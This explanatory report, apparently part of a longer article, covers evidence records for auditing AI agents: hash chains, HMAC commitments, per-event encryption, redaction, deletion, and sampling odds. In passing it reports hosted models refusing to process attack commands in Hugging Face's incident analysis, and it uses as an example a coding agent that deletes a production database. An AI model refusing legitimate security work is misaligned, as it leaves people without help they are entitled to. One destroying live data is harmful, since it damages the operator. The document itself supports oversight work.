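When the rule needs judgement, grouping similar actions leaves less to read. Hugging Face sorted the 17,600 actions into about 6,280 clusters, which would take just over four days to read at one a minute. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its analysis agents did in hours what would usually take days. Commercially hosted models refused to process the attack commands, so the company ran an open model on its own machines, which also kept the credentials in the log in-house. But the later investigation of the same attack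 showed that analysis agents can miss or misread cases, so people still need to check some of their work.

### Engineering work

The software can be small. The mechanism behind the *Hearsay* ledger takes about 230 lines of standard parts, plus 15 to 26 lines of rules for each record format. The prototype in *Agent Flight Recorder* has about 1,500 lines, and the halo-record package has about 5,300. These counts leave out much of the work, such as keeping keys safe for years and persuading another organization to hold records. Zhu and Chang say a real deployment of ClaimReceipt would need independent custody of the keys, along with rules for access, retention and deletion.

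The choice of outside witness also affects the cost. For a company's internal audits, *Agent Flight Recorder* recommends a hash chain on storage that nobody can overwrite. Two organizations that have agreed on an auditor may find a transparency log or a timestamping service simpler and cheaper. Publishing hashes on a blockchain makes sense mainly when the parties to a dispute never agreed on a neutral witness. The preprint estimates that this costs $2.30 per 100,000 events, with one hash published for every 100 events, based on 100 transactions measured on a test network. Someone also has to store the evidence itself and make it available to the reviewer.

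### Hiding a price behind a commitment

A company can publish a hash of private data now and show the data to a reviewer later. This can hide a long, unpredictable document, but it doesn't hide a payment amount. If a competitor knows the amount was less than $10,000, there are only a million possibilities in cents, and a computer can hash them all within seconds to find the one that matches.

A secret random value prevents this. Zhu and Chang calculate the commitment as

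commitment = HMAC-SHA256ₙ(tag ‖ length of x ‖ x)

Here x is the private data, tag is a label, and ‖ joins the items together. HMAC-SHA256 is a hash computed with a secret key, in this case a random 32-byte value n. The competitor can still guess that x is $4,800, but can't test the guess without n, which has 2²⁵⁶ possible values.

To open the commitment, the company gives the reviewer x and n, and the reviewer repeats the calculation. The company can't in practice claim a different amount, because it would have to find another input with the same result. Each commitment needs its own n. If the company used the same n for every payment, a reviewer who received it for one payment could guess the amounts of all the others.

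### Encryption and redaction

The company still has to store the private data, which Zhu and Chang encrypt so that only the holder of the auditor's key can read it. The encrypted data takes up 6.21 KB of the 9.9 KB, the public receipt 2.64 KB, and the ticket that registered the transaction beforehand 1.05 KB. The auditor can read the buyer's whole private profile, including the maximum price the buyer would pay, so the buyer has to trust the auditor with it.

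*Agent Flight Recorder* describes a way to disclose less. The system encrypts each event with its own key, so an auditor who is investigating three events out of a thousand can receive just three keys. The software derives the keys in two steps:

group key = HKDF(master secret, group number)

event key = HKDF(group key, event number)

HKDF is a standard function for producing keys. An auditor can't work backwards from an event key to the group key, but anyone who gets the group key can calculate the key for every event in that group. According to the preprint, the method therefore protects the other events only if the audit is cooperative. A court order for the group key would expose all of them.

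Redaction removes the private data from the record. Halo-record keeps hashes and redacted summaries of an action's arguments, and finds sensitive text by searching for common formats of secrets and personal data. This search would probably miss a description that identifies a patient without naming them. It can also lead to the removal of something the verdict depends on, such as an email's recipient. A safer method is to commit to the original value before redacting it and keep the original encrypted.

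*AIVS* (Stone, 2026), an individual Internet-Draft, specifies a format that saves space and protects secrets but can miss serious tampering. Its smallest record takes about 200 bytes, but it covers a scan of one web page and has no field for an action's arguments. The full format stores each action's inputs and outputs but leaves them out of the entry's hash, so someone could change the recipient of a stored email and every hash and signature would still verify. The draft also requires software to redact any input whose name contains "key", which would remove a harmless search term from a field called "keyword".

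### When the operator has to delete data

Data protection rules can limit how much personal data a company keeps and require the company to delete some of it. This conflicts with keeping detailed evidence, and Nian and colleagues leave the conflict unresolved. A hash chain makes the problem worse if the entries themselves contain personal data, because deleting an entry breaks the chain.

The usual remedy is to keep personal data outside the chain and put only a commitment inside it, computed from the data and a secret random value. The company can then delete the data and the random value without breaking the chain. The commitment still shows that a record existed, but nobody can use it to test guesses about the record's contents. If the chain contained a bare hash of a price instead, anyone could still recover the price after the deletion by hashing possible prices until one matched.

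In *Agent Flight Recorder*'s design, erasing an event requires the operator to delete every copy of its encrypted data, because the operator can derive a destroyed key again from the master secret. The record still keeps details such as the tool's name and the time in readable form. A company should determine whether these details legally count as personal data before it publishes anything on a blockchain, where it can't delete an entry.

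Once the data is deleted, a reviewer may no longer be able to reach a verdict. An auditor could check the action before the deletion and sign the result, but later readers would have to trust the auditor. Alternatively, the provider could delete its records after a set time unless the user requests an audit, as *IMMACULATE* describes. The deadline has to allow for incidents that are discovered late. Services Australia heard about the intrusion into its portal 12 weeks after it happened, so under a 30-day limit, the evidence would have been deleted before the agency knew to ask for it. Operators should also suspend deletion, where the law allows, once a dispute begins.

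### Checking a sample

A reviewer can save time by checking a random sample. Suppose 1% of an agent's actions violate a rule, and the reviewer checks 300 actions from a large log. The chance that all 300 comply is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, so the chance of finding at least one violation is:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95.1%

At one action a minute, this takes five hours instead of the 12 days for the full log. Rarer violations need larger samples.

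| Share of actions that violate the rule | Chance that 300 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Over 99.9% | 59 |
| 1% | 95.1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 25.9% | 2,995 |

The calculation assumes that the reviewer recognizes every violation in the sample. A reviewer who noticed only half of them would have a 78% chance of finding one at the 1% rate, and would need about 600 checks to reach 95%. The calculation also assumes that the operator can't influence which entries are checked. The reviewer should therefore have the operator commit to the whole log before choosing entries at random. *IMMACULATE* describes a similar precaution for testing model providers, in which the auditor reveals its identity only after receiving the answers.

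A clean sample doesn't show that every action complied. One destructive command among 17,600 actions has only a 1.7% chance of appearing in a sample of 300. Reviewers should check all the most dangerous actions and sample the rest.

The software should record every action, even if people review only a sample. If an operator records only one action in a hundred, a disputed action will probably have no record, and nobody can recover inputs that the software never saved. In *IMMACULATE*'s design, the server records data for every query because the auditor could later choose any of them.

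### When cost or privacy should win

Nian and colleagues consider the objection that auditing agents is too costly or invasive. They answer that operators should design the evidence better, for example by recording only what their policies require and encrypting it. The measurements support this answer as far as delay is concerned, but they don't show that review is cheap. A small firm whose agent sorts newsletters could reasonably decide not to pay for an outside witness or a regular audit.

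The privacy objection is stronger. A detailed log gathers data from many systems in one place, so a thief could steal it all without having to break into each system. The log may also reveal which employees approved what, and when. Encryption limits who can read the log but doesn't remove the risk. Nian and colleagues concede they haven't established which privacy protections leave enough detail for an audit.

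Sometimes the operator should keep less evidence and accept that reviewers won't be able to reach a verdict in some cases. Suppose a hospital's agent summarizes medical notes for a doctor who has the notes open and checks the summary. Keeping another copy of the notes for every summary would add risk and settle few disputes. The hospital should state in advance which questions reviewers won't be able to answer from its records, so that nobody mistakes a missing record for proof that nothing went wrong.

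### Choosing the evidence for an action

An operator should first record the facts its rules depend on, for every action, unless privacy is a good reason not to. It can then compare the cost of any further evidence with the expected loss from a dispute it can't settle. Suppose one in 1,000 payments of $4,800 leads to a dispute, and the company loses the whole amount if it can't show that the payment was allowed:

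0.001 × $4,800 = $4.80

Storing a 10 KB packet costs far less than the expected loss. Having an employee spend five minutes checking each such payment would cost $5 at $60 an hour, slightly more than that loss. The probabilities are guesses, but the comparison shows that staff time deserves more attention than storage.

The choice depends on the stakes, whether the action can be undone, and how likely an outsider is to dispute it. If someone can easily undo the action, the software can write the record in the background. *Authenticated Workflows* describes this kind of logging, which avoids delay but might lose the latest entries in a crash. If nobody can undo the action, the agent should wait until the record is safely stored and should not act if recording fails. The more likely an outsider is to dispute the action, the stronger the case for a second writer and longer retention.

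| | File read | $4,800 payment | Production deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes | Usually low | Moderate | Potentially the whole business |
| Can someone undo it? | No, but harm usually requires a further step | Perhaps, if the supplier cooperates | Only with a working backup |
| Likelihood of dispute | Low | Moderate | High if anything goes wrong |
| Evidence | File, version, type of data, time | Amount, payee, earlier payments, approval, policy and program versions, bank record | Exact command, target, environment, permissions, policy version, approval of that command, result |
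| Before the action | No wait for a person | Automatic check, and a person if the day's total exceeds $5,000 | A person's approval and a record stored outside the agent's control |
| Review | Sample | Program checks all, people check mismatches | People check every one |

A file read needs more evidence if the file contains customer data, because a rule may restrict what the agent can do next. In that case, the software should record the read before it releases the data. A hash and a version number are usually enough to identify the file, as long as the company keeps that version.

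The company can encrypt the supplier's details and the payment amount, publish only a commitment to them, and open the commitment if the supplier or an auditor disputes the payment.

One of the main examples in *Agent Flight Recorder* is a coding agent that deletes a production database. Investigators have to find out which command ran, which check evaluated it and whether a person approved it. The paper's proposed record also includes the request shown to the approver and whether the command ran in development, staging or production. Without a record of the environment, an investigator might not be able to tell a routine cleanup of a test database from the deletion of the live one.
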